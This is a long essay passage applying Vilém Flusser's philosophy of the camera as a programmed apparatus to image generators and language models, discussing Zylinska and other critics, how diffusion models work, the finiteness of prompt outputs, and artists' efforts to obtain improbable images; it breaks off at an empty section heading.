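# Vilém Flusser's theory of the apparatus and its application to generative AI

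## Flusser's theory of the apparatus and what Flusser wrote about artificial intelligence

Vilém Flusser (1920–1991) was a Czech-born Brazilian philosopher who wrote about language, media and photography. He fled Prague in 1939 and reached São Paulo via London, according to Flusser Club's *Vilém Flusser*. He left Brazil in the early 1970s, when the aftermath of the military coup had made it hard for him to lecture and publish, and later settled in Provence, according to Flusser Studies, a journal devoted to his work. His best-known idea is that a camera is a programmed device and its operator carries out its program. He called such a device an apparatus. Critics now apply the idea to image generators such as DALL·E and Midjourney, which make pictures from a written request, and to large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

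Flusser died before generative AI systems existed, so applying his theory to them has to start from what he wrote about the camera, mostly in two short books published in 1983 and 1985.

### Tools, machines and apparatuses

In *Towards A Philosophy of Photography* (1983), Flusser starts with tools and machines, which a camera might be mistaken for. A tool extends part of the body and changes something in the world. With a needle, for example, a person turns animal skin into a shoe, a form that skin would never take by itself. A machine is a tool built using a scientific theory. Before the Industrial Revolution, a craftsman stood among his tools and swapped one for another, but in the factory the machine stayed in place while the workers came and went.

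The camera fits neither description well. It rests on scientific theory, but the photographer doesn't reshape the thing in front of the lens. The camera produces a surface covered with symbols, which people value for its information and hardly at all for the paper. Writers, composers and accountants had always done this kind of work. An apparatus does it automatically, and Flusser considers that automation the essential point.

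He draws a political conclusion from this. He thinks the better question about a camera is who programs it, rather than who owns it as one would ask about factory machines, because the buyer pays less for the metal and glass than for the program that lets them produce photographs. The photographic industry programs the camera, the wider industrial complex programs the photographic industry, the socio-economic system programs that complex, and the hierarchy has no top. "Apparatus" therefore covers the camera together with the companies and institutions behind it. This makes the word ambiguous, because a claim about "the apparatus" may concern a shutter or a whole economy. A Marxist will also object that companies such as Kodak have owners. Flusser knew the objection and answered that apparatuses now run without regard to anyone's intentions, including their owners', but he gives little argument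 for this.

### The program and the functionary

A camera's program is the set of all the photographs it can take, which Flusser describes as "large, but not infinite". He compares it to chess, where the rules fix every possible game in advance but players still spend their lives finding new ones. In *Into the Universe of Technical Images*, the English translation of the 1985 book, Flusser (2011) defines the idea more generally and calls it "competence", the sum of all the combinations that the rules allow from a stock of elements. Chess has a larger competence than checkers, and each new camera has a larger one than the last. A camera with ten apertures, ten shutter speeds and ten focusing distances, for example, offers a thousand combinations of settings even before the photographer chooses a subject.

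Most photographs repeat pictures that already exist, and Flusser calls these redundant. An informative photograph is an improbable one, and it uses up a possibility in the camera's program that had not yet been realised. Serious photographers look for such possibilities by turning the camera this way and that, and the world outside is little more than a pretext. For the game to last, the program must contain more possibilities than all photographers together could ever realise.

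The claim that the program is finite is important to Flusser's theory, but he barely argues for it. In chess, it follows from the board and the pieces. It is less obvious for a camera pointed at an open world. Flusser relies on the idea that the camera's controls divide space and time into separate regions (close-up or long view, quick glance or slow look), which may be true of the controls without being true of everything in front of the camera.

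The photographer's choices appear free, but they are all between categories that the camera already offers. Even an artistic or political aim has to become a setting before it can affect the picture. Flusser wrote in 1985 that "the photographer can only desire what the apparatus can do". He calls such a person a functionary, meaning someone who operates an apparatus by choosing among the possibilities in its program. A photographer who builds a new kind of camera escapes this position, but only by becoming a programmer. Flusser also applies the term "functionary" to bank clerks and presidents.

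Flusser is most critical of hobby photographers. He writes that the album of a trip to Italy records where the camera stood and what it did there. The industry watches how people use its cameras and improves the next model accordingly, so users help to extend the program they are carrying out.

### The black box

A black box is a device whose user controls the inputs and outputs without seeing what happens in between. A photographer can operate a camera and get pictures from it without knowing any optics or chemistry. Flusser thinks the functionary controls the apparatus through its inputs and outputs, but is also controlled by it because its inner workings are hidden.

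Flusser conflates two ideas here, that users can't see the mechanism and that even all of them together couldn't exhaust what the program allows. These are distinct. Chess is inexhaustible but has no hidden parts, and a repairer who understood every spring in a camera still couldn't take every photograph it allows. Calling a computer system a black box in Flusser's sense is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which idea is meant.

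### Why a photograph encodes texts

A technical image is an image produced by an apparatus. Flusser argued that such images depict concepts from scientific texts, and the world only indirectly. In his account, people first made pictures of the world, such as cave paintings. In the second millennium BC they invented linear writing, which arranged the elements of pictures in rows to explain the pictures. Writing led to science, and science led to the camera. A photograph is therefore three steps removed from the world, while a cave painting is only one.

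Black-and-white photographs are his best example. Nothing in the world is perfectly black or perfectly white, since these are limits defined in optics (no light, all light). A black-and-white print thus shows a landscape in the terms of a theory. Flusser thought colour film made this worse. Chemists worked out the green of a photographed lawn, but because it looks natural, viewers are less likely to notice its origin than they are with grey. They take the photograph for a trace the world has left by itself, like a fingerprint, and so see no need to interpret it. Flusser expected such images, and the programs behind them, to replace linear writing as the main way of making sense of the world, a condition he called post-history.

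The obvious objection is that without the lawn there would be no picture of the lawn. Flusser grants an "indirect and roundabout connection" but does not pursue the point. Mark Poster, introducing the English translation of Flusser, finds him least convincing here, because photographs, at least before digital technology, did copy what stood in front of them, and the public was not simply wrong to treat them as copies. The argument is easier to defend for images that computers synthesise, such as Flusser's own example from 1985, a picture of an aeroplane that nobody had yet built.

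### Playing against the apparatus

Even if the functionary's wishes come from the program, Flusser finds some freedom in the practice of experimental photographers. He says they show that a person can outwit the apparatus, smuggle human intentions into its program, and force it to produce something improbable and unforeseeable. They can also despise the device and its products and care only about information. On this view, freedom "equals playing against the apparatus".

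Flusser's 1983 book contradicts itself on this point, and his followers have inherited the problem. Early in the book, every photograph realises a possibility that the program already contains. By the end, the experimental photographer is trying to put into the image something that was not in the program. The 1985 book has a more careful and consistent version, in which the aim is to obtain what is improbable *within* the program. This is a more modest freedom, like that of a chess player who finds a move nobody has tried but leaves the rules unchanged. It is also temporary, because Flusser held that apparatuses absorb every attempt at liberation and are enriched by it.

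### What Flusser called artificial intelligence

Flusser used the term "artificial intelligence" in both lectures and books. For *La caméra photographique est une intelligence artificielle* (2026), Lenot searched a database of Flusser's French texts, along with texts in other languages available online, and found 28 original mentions in French. Eleven of these come from one lecture in Aix-en-Provence in November 1985. Lenot also counts 19 uses in *Into the Universe of Technical Images* and 23 in *Die Schrift*, the 1987 book on the future of writing. The earliest mention is in an April 1982 lecture in Marseille on the school of the future, and the latest is in the lecture Flusser gave in Prague two days before his death. The search was only partial for languages other than French, so there may be more mentions.

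Flusser uses the plural, "artificial intelligences", about two-thirds of the time, and by it he means devices. He writes much less often of artificial intelligence as a field of research.

Flusser did not always use "artificial intelligence" for the same devices. In the Aix lecture he used it for the automation of "informing", or giving things an improbable form. He remarked that this automation was older than people supposed, since "La caméra photographique est une intelligence artificielle" (the camera is an artificial intelligence). Amateur snapshots were his example of an artificial intelligence out of control. In a short addition to the German photography book in 1989, he wrote that all apparatuses are calculating machines and "in this sense" artificial intelligences, even if the inventors of the camera could not have realised it.

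Elsewhere Flusser uses "artificial intelligence" to mean something closer to a computer. In *Die Schrift*, artificial intelligences count and put signs in order, and they are "stupider but far faster" than people. The printed book also counts as a piece of artificial intelligence there, because it stores letters outside the head. In a 1986 article, Flusser describes artificial intelligences as a social class that does the work of craftsmen, while robots do the work of slaves and all human beings live as philosopher-kings. In a 1988 lecture in Bern, he describes them as knots in a social network, in places that people could occupy just as well.

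Lenot finds that Flusser's use of the words "artificial intelligence" changed little between 1982 and 1991. Lenot concludes that their meanings in his work are unrelated to the current one, but grants that some of his visions were prescient. The abstract in Flusser Studies' *Vilém Flusser and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the conclusion that the words "have little to do with the meaning of AI today".

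This seems right about the phrase "artificial intelligence", and only partly because forty years have passed. Lenot and co-editor Baruch Gottlieb recall in *Introduction* that John McCarthy had coined the term in 1956. A research field of that name existed throughout Flusser's career, but the passages Lenot collected do not engage with it. Yet if every apparatus is an artificial intelligence, as Flusser wrote in the 1989 addition, then what he wrote about cameras was already about artificial intelligence as he understood it. Whether it also applies to today's systems depends on whether they are apparatuses in his sense, which can't be settled by counting how often he used the phrase.

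### Turing's judge and Flusser's chimpanzee

*Flusser on Artificial Intelligence* (Tratnik, 2025), published a few months before Lenot's count, opens by stating that Flusser did not explicitly address artificial intelligence. Lenot's count refutes this statement if it is taken literally. But if it means that Flusser left no worked-out account of the subject, it agrees with Lenot, who says that Flusser had no global vision of AI.

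Tratnik's main contribution is to contrast Flusser with Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if an interrogator conversing with it could not tell it from a human being. The test measures only performance, not what goes on inside the machine. In Tratnik's reading, Flusser looks at the program, which fixes a finite set of possibilities. The machine runs through them, and the human user picks. Such a machine "does not evolve; it does not learn". It can recombine given elements, which Tratnik, following one of Flusser's essays, calls variational creativity, but it can't produce anything radically new except by mistake. Tratnik leaves open whether the errors of present-day models could count as creative in that sense.

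The contrast is useful, but Flusser's 1985 book complicates it. He imagines a chimpanzee hitting typewriter keys until, after millions of years, it produces the very text he is writing. He asks whether anyone could tell the two texts apart if they matched letter for letter, then asks the same about a text produced by a word processor. This is an extreme version of Turing's test, in which the outputs are so alike that no judge could distinguish them. Flusser says explicitly that his question concerns the difference between human and artificial intelligence.

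Flusser then turns from the output to the rules behind it, as Tratnik describes. The chimpanzee may strike any key in any order and is in that sense the freest writer. A stenographer copying the text is the least free, and the word processor is somewhere in between. Flusser asks where he belongs on this scale and whether a reader could tell from the page, a question he calls uncomfortable. In the end he falls back on his experience of writing, which feels free to him even though he knows that the keys belong to a programmed device. This is a weak argument, though he doesn't present it as a strong one.

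Flusser also thought that apparatuses change over time. In his account of the camera industry, programs improve through feedback from users. In the 1985 book, he predicts that artificial intelligences will grow steadily more competent and more "like geniuses", until they merge with human ones as photographer and camera had already begun to do. Tratnik's machine that never learns fairly describes a single camera in 1983, but it leaves out the later developments Flusser expected.

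### How the reading grew

For a long time, hardly anyone connected Flusser with AI. According to Lenot and Gottlieb, the phrase "artificial intelligence" first appeared in the journal Flusser Studies in May 2015, in passing, and again in 2016, 2021 and 2025. The first essays they know of on the subject were published elsewhere in 2023, one by two researchers in Rio de Janeiro and one by Rita Raley and Russell Samolsky of UC Santa Barbara. Flusser Studies published its own first essay on it in May 2024 and Tratnik's in November 2025. Lenot and Gottlieb's list does not include Joanna Zylinska's books, which also read image generators through Flusser. ChatGPT and the popular image generators reached the public in 2022, which suggests that they prompted this interest in Flusser.

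The special issue of May 2026 contains 29 contributions by 32 authors, including artists, in the four languages that Flusser wrote in. Its four parts cover playing against the apparatus, technical images, language and linearity, and "neg-anthropology", Flusser's term for his late attempt to think about human beings without assuming a fixed human essence. One contributor, the Korean photographer Sangwoo Park, objects to Flusser's "excessive theoretical ambition" in reducing all human thoughts and attitudes to elements of apparatus programs. The editors complain that Flusser "studiously avoids" capitalism, and several of the essays try to address this by examining the mines, data centres and underpaid labour on which generative AI depends.

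## Zylinska's reading of image generators as a stage of photography

Joanna Zylinska is a media philosopher and artist at King's College London who has applied Flusser to AI in several books and articles. She holds that pictures from Stable Diffusion or DALL·E are the latest stage of photography, after the analogue, digital and networked stages, even though an image generator has no lens and nothing stands in front of it. She began making this argument before such generators existed.

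### Photography without a photographer

Zylinska's 2017 book *Nonhuman Photography* is about photographs that are not "of, by, or for the human", as she recalls in *The Perception Machine* (2023). She argued that security cameras, drones, endoscopes and satellites already took most images, and not for human viewers. Theories that treated photography as an art, a profession or a social habit therefore missed most of it.

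In a related article, *The Creative Power of Nonhuman Photography*, Zylinska makes the stronger claim that *all* photography is to some extent nonhuman, including holiday snapshots. She says people react too quickly to make real decisions and recreate pictures they already know, such as the toddler running towards its mother or the couple in front of the Taj Mahal. She quotes Flusser's remark that "weddings conform to a photographic program".

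Zylinska uses this against the photography theorist John Tagg. In a 2008 essay, Tagg worried about the cameras that enforce London's congestion charge. These cameras pass number plates to computers, and nobody needs to look at a picture until a case reaches court. For Tagg, photography had become "an utterly dead thing". Zylinska replies that he blames photography for what its users do, and that photography had a nonhuman side from the start.

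The reply is only partly convincing. A satellite does take pictures without a photographer, but photographing birthday cakes is a human convention, and calling it nonhuman stretches the word. The reply does support a narrower point. Phones now combine several exposures into one "good" picture after the user presses the button, and anyone who accepts the result as a photograph can't exclude generated pictures merely because software composed them.

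### From creative computers to creative humans

In *AI Art*, Zylinska (2020) argues that whether computers can be creative is the wrong question, because it assumes that humans are self-contained decision-makers and that computers are poor copies of them. People usually ask this question about projects like the new "Rembrandt" that Microsoft and its partners unveiled in Amsterdam in 2016. An algorithm analysed more than 300 scans of Rembrandt's paintings to identify their typical features, and a 3D printer then produced a portrait with the texture of oil paint.

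She takes her alternative from Flusser, who wrote that in photography "human beings and apparatus merge into a unity". If so, creativity belongs to the pair, and the better question is "in what way can the human be creative?" She also says that people carry out a program in their DNA, but denies that this makes them clockwork. She argues that artists have always worked together with things other than themselves, such as drugs, viruses and tools.

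Extending "program" to DNA makes Flusser's theory somewhat less useful for analyzing Microsoft. His question of who programs the apparatus has at least a partial answer for a camera, but nobody wrote human DNA. The new question also doesn't settle the old one, since a person can accept that no artist ever worked alone and still want to know how much the software contributed to the "Rembrandt".

*AI Art* is much harsher about actual AI art. Many of the works Zylinska discusses were made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces images and a second judges whether they are convincing, so that both improve. Mike Tyka, a Google scientist, used one to make portraits of imaginary people from thousands of faces on the photo site Flickr. Zylinska calls much of this art "a glorified version of candy crush", after the mobile game in which players match coloured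 sweets. It promises novelty but produces endless variations within a closed system, images that Flusser would have called redundant.

Four years later, in *After AI Art*, Zylinska (2024) repeats the Candy Crush criticism but says it is time to move on from those first works and from the critical responses to them, including her own. She now asks which kinds of creative work people want to value, and what schools, galleries and working conditions would make that work possible, given that many artists fear for their income.

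This is an improvement, because "merging into a unity", which Tyka and his software had done as thoroughly as anyone, does not distinguish a good collaboration from a bad one. Zylinska also takes up a suggestion by the computer artist Frieder Nake, whom the Oxford Internet Institute quoted in a 2022 report on AI and the arts. Nake suggests that the work of art is the entire set of images a system can produce, and that a single picture is only an instance of it. This idea is very close to Flusser's "program", except that the artist is now the programmer.

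### The perception machine

The title of the 2023 book draws on both Flusser and Paul Virilio, the French theorist who wrote *The Vision Machine*. Zylinska uses "perception machine" to mean a layered system that includes the eyes and brains of people and other animals, the cameras and scanners that make images, the networks and data centres behind them, and the states and companies that use images. Virilio regretted that machines were taking over human sight. Zylinska answers that human sight was never free of machinery, and that the system can be changed from within.

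Zylinska takes over Flusser's nested apparatus and adds the human body to it. Her version keeps the ambiguity of his, since a claim about "the perception machine" may concern a retina or a government. Like Flusser, she cares less about what an image shows than about what happens to it. For example, software tags, copies and transmits a picture of a cat, and may carry out a command in response to it, whether or not anyone looks at it.

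Zylinska disagrees with Flusser about the future of photography. He wrote in 1985 that photography was "about to become redundant", because people would no longer be able to tell depictions from computed models. She thinks the practice may become obsolete but wants to keep the word. For her, photography is whatever "looks and feels like photography to the human observer".

Andrew Dewdney, who studies networked images at London South Bank University, takes the opposite view in *Forget Photography*. He thinks the word "photography" prevents people from understanding what computers have done to images, and he wants to drop it, partly because of photography's role in colonialism. Zylinska shares much of his criticism but objects that people still enjoy taking and sending photographs, and that photographs fill the databases from which computers learn to recognise things. She admits that her choice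 of word is also emotional: "I want photography to go on".

If photography is defined by its look, a generator's lifelike street scene counts as photography but its watercolour of the same street doesn't, even though both come from the same process and training. A sufficiently careful painting would also count.

DALL·E 2 plays a small part in the book. In June 2022 Zylinska entered the book's title as a prompt and, on the second attempt, got a grid of images resembling a 1924 poster by the Russian artist Aleksandr Rodchenko that shows a large eye and two cameras. The lettering was nonsense because, she says, the model treated the words as a picture. The grid opens the book and does little more than illustrate her claim that the line between capturing and creating images has blurred, since it came from one phrase and a choice among the results.

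A more substantial experiment, in the fifth chapter, used older software. Chris Marker's *La Jetée* (1962) is a film made almost entirely of still photographs, about a man sent through time after a third world war. Zylinska trained a GAN on stills from it and had GPT-2, an early language model, continue its opening line. In the resulting nine-minute film, mothers turn into fathers and "he" becomes "she". She reads these slips as a way out of Marker's very masculine story. But GPT-2 was prone to describing characters inconsistently, and she chose to keep its mistakes, so she seems to deserve most of the credit for the new story. She says she chose the weaker models because their errors were still visible.

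### How a diffusion model makes a picture

In *Diffused Seeing*, Zylinska (2024) offers a better argument than resemblance for treating Stable Diffusion's images as photographic. The model learned from captioned pictures, most of them photographs, in LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs gathered automatically from websites. On this account, a generated image is photographic because of the pictures the model learned from, even when it looks like a watercolour.

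A diffusion model learns by having pictures spoiled and trying to work out how. During training, a program takes a picture and adds random noise to it in stages, until only something like television static remains. In the standard version, which Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published in 2020, the picture at stage *t* is

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original picture, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over the stages, so the result starts as almost all picture and ends as almost all noise.

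The neural network receives the noisy picture, the number of the stage and, in a model that works from text, the caption. It then estimates the noise, ε. The training program added that noise, so it can measure the error in the estimate and adjust the network slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this across the whole collection.

To generate an image, the program starts with fresh noise and gives the network the user's prompt instead of a caption. The network estimates the noise, and a procedure called a sampler removes some of it. The slightly cleaner result goes back into the network, and the process repeats. Zylinska shows this for a portrait of a cyborg in front of a city, using ten steps and ten different samplers. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, in what engineers call latent space, and expands it into a full picture at the end.

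"Removing noise" is slightly misleading, because there is no picture underneath. The network was trained on photographs with added noise, and it processes pure static as if it were one of them. The result is a picture that is likely given the training collection and the prompt.

Generating an image from noise fits Flusser's idea of a finite program better than the camera did. The same starting noise, prompt and settings produce the same picture, and a computer can store only finitely many values of each. The set of possible images is therefore finite and fixed once training ends, though it is too large for anyone to look through.

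### Does generation reverse entropy?

In physics, entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and it tends to increase. Flusser used the word for a general drift towards formlessness, which people resist by producing information. One of his examples was a university lecture, where the speaker's voice ends up as a little heat in the room but the audience has learned something. He called photographs "negatively entropic clusters", meaning that someone had deliberately given form to scattered possibilities.

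Zylinska describes diffusion in terms of entropy, which increases when noise is added in training and decreases when an image is generated from noise. This reversal gives her hope because it suggests that the technology contains a force working against sameness and could help people picture a different future, though she grants that nothing guarantees the future will be good. She disagrees here with David Golumbia, who linked generative AI to nihilism and fascism, and with the technology critic Paris Marx, who wrote that generative models "can only take what already exists".

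The comparison with physics partly explains how the software works. Ho, Jain and Abbeel drew on thermodynamics, and the mathematics of adding noise to a picture resembles that of ink spreading through water. If each step is small enough, the step that undoes it also has a simple form, which is why a network can learn it. The model can reverse the process, as nobody can with ink, because it has stored a great deal about what pictures look like during training. The order in the finished image comes from that stored information. The computer gives off heat as it runs, so total entropy still rises, as it did in Flusser's lecture room.

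But reversing entropy in the physical sense doesn't support the hope. Flusser valued improbable images, and diffusion models are trained to produce probable ones. A picture of a dog on a beach is far more orderly than static, but it may also be very predictable. Every generated image reverses entropy in this sense, including any that Zylinska would compare to Candy Crush, so Paris Marx could accept the physics without changing the criticism.

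Some of the confusion comes from the word "information". Zylinska writes that in information theory high entropy means low information value. But Claude Shannon, who founded the theory, held that less predictable messages have higher entropy and carry more information. By his measure, static contains a lot of information, though it means nothing to a viewer. Flusser wanted images that were both surprising and meaningful, and neither measure captures that combination.

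Zylinska also sees the tendency towards instability in generators that don't use diffusion, such as Google's Parti. She sees it too in the finances of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, which by early 2024 had failed to pay Amazon for computing. If her argument holds for those cases, it can't depend on how the software removes noise. She defends metaphors because they influence what scientists do, and thermodynamics did influence the inventors of diffusion models, but entropy is only a metaphor in her own argument about politics and culture.

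The "CFG scale", a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers each step, looks more promising. Zylinska ran one prompt at different values of it in October 2023. Lower values generally give more varied pictures that follow the prompt less closely, so a user looking for improbable images can adjust this setting.

### Hands and kisses

In 2022 and early 2023, image generators were notorious for drawing hands with too many fingers. The art historian Amanda Wasielewski took this as a sign that the generators did not understand what they depicted. They had learned patterns in flat images, she argued, while people know hands from having them. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and educator, noticed a similar flaw in DALL·E 2's pictures of couples kissing, who looked "as if an invisible barrier" stood between them.

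Zylinska expected more data to remove the strange bodies from generated images, but she objected to treating them as faults because that assumes a generator is meant to imitate what already exists. She compared them to surrealism and photomontage, and asked Stable Diffusion for "fingers kissing" to see what else it would do. She thought such images showed how unstable our ideas of a normal body are.

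She was right about the faults. Image generators have improved greatly since then, and an ordinary request for a hand now usually produces five fingers. They improved without acquiring bodies, so bad hands were poor evidence for Wasielewski's conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right. The improvement also weakens Zylinska's argument. She wrote that the errors let people see the stitching "for a time at least", and that time was short. Users who want strange bodies from a current model generally have to ask for them, so the strangeness is the user's idea.

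### Photographs, data patterns or something else

Salvaggio also disputes that generated images are photographs. Zylinska quotes him describing them as "data patterns inscribed into pictures", closer to infographics than to photographs. On this view, a generated image of a kiss is evidence about the pictures of kisses in the training data, not about any particular couple.

Zylinska replies that photography has always been a kind of visualisation. Flusser described photographs as "computed possibilities", and the theorist Yanai Toister calls the medium a "Visualization Turing Machine", a general device for turning data into images. This shows that photographs are visualisations, but some visualisations, such as bar charts, aren't photographs. Salvaggio's distinction also has practical value, because a court or a newspaper needs to know whether a picture records an event or summarises a collection.

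Nikoleta Kerinska avoids the choice between photograph and infographic by treating generated pictures as a third generation of technical images, built by sampling. This keeps them within Flusser's broader category while recognizing as new that the system generates each picture from patterns it learned from earlier ones.

Sofia Chefalo and Vinzenz Aubry emphasise light, and argue that these images have lost their link to it. Their example is the moon as photographed by Samsung phones, whose software can recognise the moon and add detail that the lens did not capture. The example is useful because it is hard to classify as either recording or generating. Light from the moon entered the phone when the owner took the picture, but some of the visible surface came from what the software had learned from other pictures of the moon.

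Flusser's theory applies to generated images because they are clearly technical images, whether or not they are photographs. Calling them photographs invites the objection that a photograph of a lawn needs a lawn, while a generated image of one needs only a prompt and a model trained on captioned pictures.

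## Prompting as work for a program, and attempts to play against it

Several contributors to Flusser Studies say that, in Flusser's terms, a person who writes prompts for an image generator is a functionary of its program, just as a photographer is a functionary of the camera's program. Whether they are right depends on how much of the picture the prompt determines.

### What the user chooses

In January 2024 a researcher preparing a conference paper asked Midjourney for an image of a group of scholars at a meeting of the Nordic Society of Aesthetics in Iceland. As *Prompting Aesthetic Ideologies of Generative Text-to-Image AI* (2025) recounts, Midjourney returned four pictures, its default number. The researcher had chosen the words and could keep one of the pictures or ask again. Users can also set the seed, the number from which the software generates its starting noise, but most let the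 software pick one at random.

The makers of a generator decide the rest beforehand. They collect the captioned pictures from which the model learns what a "scholar" looks like. If most pictures captioned with that word show elderly men in front of bookshelves, a vague request for a scholar will tend to produce the same. The makers also filter the training data, block some requests, and choose defaults, such as how glossy a picture looks when the prompt doesn't mention it.

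Even the effect of the user's words depends on a component the maker chose, the text encoder, which turns a prompt into lists of numbers that steer the image. Jaret Burkett, who develops software for retraining image models, observes that an encoder trained only on text places different colours close together, because people use colour words in similar sentences (reported by Jely in *Flusser et l'IA générative*). An encoder also trained on pictures places them further apart, which gives the user finer control. Black Forest Labs switched from a text-only encoder in Flux 1 (2024) to one also trained on pictures in Flux 2 (2025), so the same request for a crimson coat may produce a different coat in each.

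Jely also describes how companies and users chain such components together. A language model may rewrite the prompt before the image model gets it, and other models may then retouch parts of the result. Jely uses Flusser's phrase "super black box" for a device made of many black boxes. Generators are also more opaque than cameras in that a camera engineer can explain what every part does, but the people who train a neural network can explain only some of what happens inside it. They found out by trial, for example, that the newer encoders worked better.

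### Counting the possible images

Flusser barely argued that the camera's program was finite. For an early Stable Diffusion model, anyone can work out an upper limit. Its text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, reads at most 75 tokens of a prompt (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one) and has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. In commonly used software the seed is a 32-bit number, so it has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion. With the model and all other settings fixed, the number of possible images is at most

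49,408^75 × 2^32 ≈ 10^362

Prompts shorter than 75 tokens add too little to change the exponent. The true number of distinct pictures may be lower, because different prompts can lead to the same picture.

These models normally produced colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. Such an image has 786,432 colour values, three for each pixel, and each value can be any of 256 levels. There are therefore 256^786,432 possible images, or about 10^1,893,917. Nearly all of them look like static, so it matters little that the model can't produce them.

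Comparing the user's input with the output is more telling. A full prompt and a seed together hold about 150 bytes of information, while the uncompressed picture takes up 786,432 bytes. The model and its software have to supply the rest. A photographer's settings also hold very little information, but the photographer chooses where to stand, and the scene in front of the lens supplies what the settings don't. On this measure, "functionary" fits the person writing a prompt better than the photographer.

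The total also meets Flusser's other requirement, that all users together could never exhaust the program. If eight billion people had each made one image a second since the Big Bang, they would have made fewer than 10^28. A single prompt with a 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion images, though *Prompting Aesthetic Ideologies* describes the four pictures of scholars as four out of "infinite possible visualizations". At one a second, a viewer would get through all 4.3 billion in 136 years, and many would look much alike.

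The count leaves out how probable each image is. A picture may be among the 10^362 but appear only in response to a prompt nobody would think to type. Flusser called a photograph informative when it was improbable, so he would have needed to know the probabilities as well as the total. Two pictures of the same scholars also count as different if a single pixel differs.

### Text that makes pictures

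*Prompt Culture* (2026), an article in *Theory, Culture & Society*, places prompting in Flusser's history, in which people invented writing to explain pictures. With a prompt, text produces the picture instead, an inversion the article calls "unprecedented". The article also compares prompting to ekphrasis, the classical exercise of describing something so vividly that listeners see it in their minds. Fischer and Musih make the same comparison in *Ekphrasis as Algorithmic Rhetoric in the Age of Computational Image Making*, and call the prompt an inverted ekphrasis because its words lead to an actual image.

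"Unprecedented" is too strong if Flusser was right about photography, since he thought that photographs already came from the texts of optics and chemistry. The user now writes one of the texts, which gives more freedom than the camera did. A user can write a prompt for something that no one at the company that built the model thought of, whereas a dial with ten apertures offers only ten choices.

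The article also covers the market for prompts. If a buyer can get the promised style by typing in somebody else's prompt, using the prompt takes very little skill, even if writing it took more. The article calls generated pictures "hyper-technical images", meaning technical images of technical images. The term suits Stable Diffusion because it was trained mostly on photographs, so its pictures are one step further from the world than photographs are.

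### The skilled prompter

In *Putting a White Box in the Black Box*, the artist Boris Eldagsen (2024) argues against treating every prompter as a functionary, although he does not cite Flusser. Eldagsen became known in April 2023 for turning down a Sony World Photography Award because his picture was AI-generated. He thinks whether the human or the machine leads "simply depends on the skills of the human". In his account, casual users are happy with a cool picture and don't care who led. Commercial "prompt engineers" know what they want but often repeat the clichés of their industry. The artist, or "prompt whisperer", can conduct the training data like a choir, but an artist who fails at this gets "a statistical average".

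Eldagsen's own method is much more elaborate than typing a sentence. For an exhibition in Panama in 2023, he generated abstract art and pictures of people in galleries, then blended pairs of the results. He used the blends with new text as further prompts, replaced the parts that didn't work, and extended the edges. He took two and a half weeks to work out this procedure. The figure of 150 bytes doesn't apply to it, because a reference image can carry far more information than a text prompt and each round adds new instructions.

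But a functionary can be highly skilled. *The Automation of Style* (Palmer and Sluis, 2024) discusses "seeing photographically", which meant training oneself to picture the result in advance. The ideal is associated with Edward Weston and other "straight" photographers. Weston was certainly skilled, but Palmer and Sluis describe this way of seeing as conforming to the conditions of Flusser's photographic program. Eldagsen, who has identified more than 13 kinds of element that a text prompt can contain, may likewise have learned what the generator responds to. Skill would count against Flusser's theory only if it led to images that the model seldom produces.

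Eldagsen also proposes a division of labour based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring a given space of possibilities and transforming that space. He would leave combination and exploration to AI and have people evaluate the results and work on transformation. Flusser would probably have objected, since in 1985 he saw human freedom in the search for improbable images within a program, which is exploration. Eldagsen is vague about how transformation would work. He asked Björn Ommer, whose team laid the foundations of Stable Diffusion, whether AI was capable of it, and found him extremely sceptical.

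In *Experiencing Programmed Magic*, the architect Cheong accepts the label "functionary". Cheong made an eleven-minute film of still images, shown in Seoul, about a woman who has been paralysed since birth and knows the world only by sight. Cheong originally planned to stage and photograph the scenes, but had no experience of directing. After making two storyboards from collages and sketches, Cheong tried an image generator for a third, and its pictures became the film. Some took nearly a hundred revisions of the prompt, with four results to judge each time.

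Cheong felt most like an author when composing the inputs, which drew on the earlier collages and on personal references, even though the process seems to turn the designer into a selector. Selecting also adds little information, since choosing one picture out of four adds two bits and a hundred such choices add only 25 bytes. A choice can still matter more than its size in bytes suggests, for instance when it settles the look of the whole film.

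Cheong also reports a loss, because the collages had left each scene open to several readings and the generator turned it into one clear scene. Its pictures reproduced the mood of *La Jetée*, the film on which Zylinska had trained a model, "with surprising effectiveness". Cheong wanted this, but by Flusser's standard a close match with a famous film is redundant.

### Changing the prompt

Cheong did not try to play against the generator, and gives three reasons why it would be hard. New models appear before anyone has learned the limits of the old ones. Companies train the models in advance on enormous datasets, and a user can't take them apart as they could a camera. It is also unclear whether AI is a tool or a form of intelligence. This last reason is weak, since people play chess against computers without settling that question. The other two are serious, and artists have only partly overcome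 them.

Some artists change only the prompt. Martin describes in *Jouer contre l'IA* how Seumboy Vrainom :€ asked Midjourney in 2023 for an African woman fighting a French colonist. The first results showed women alone, exoticised and sexualised. After several revisions, Vrainom got a black-and-white image of a Black woman punching a white man, and named the figures in the title as Guimbi Sankara and the colonial officer Charles Archinard. The Brazilian artist Mayara Ferrão had similar trouble with a series she published in 2024, which shows Black women kissing, marrying and holding children in the style of worn nineteenth-century photographs. Archives contain few such pictures, and Ferrão found that the generator did not readily produce them either.

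Martin describes such artists as making the machine do what it is not programmed to do, which repeats the contradiction in Flusser's 1983 book. Midjourney did produce the punch, so the image was already in its program, in the sense of "program" used here. Vrainom's failed attempts show that the image was improbable, which is what Flusser's more careful 1985 account of freedom requires. They also show that a total of possible images hides how much harder some are to obtain than others, since the colonist's victim was much harder to obtain as a fighter than as an ornament.

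An unusual prompt can still produce a conventional picture. Achim Mohné entered the 1812 text of the Grimm brothers' "Little Red Riding Hood" section by section instead of describing the scenes he wanted. According to Lenot and Gottlieb, the results had the soft light, gloomy forest and idealised figures of nineteenth-century fairy-tale illustration. Many illustrations of the tale in the training data would explain this.

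### Changing the settings

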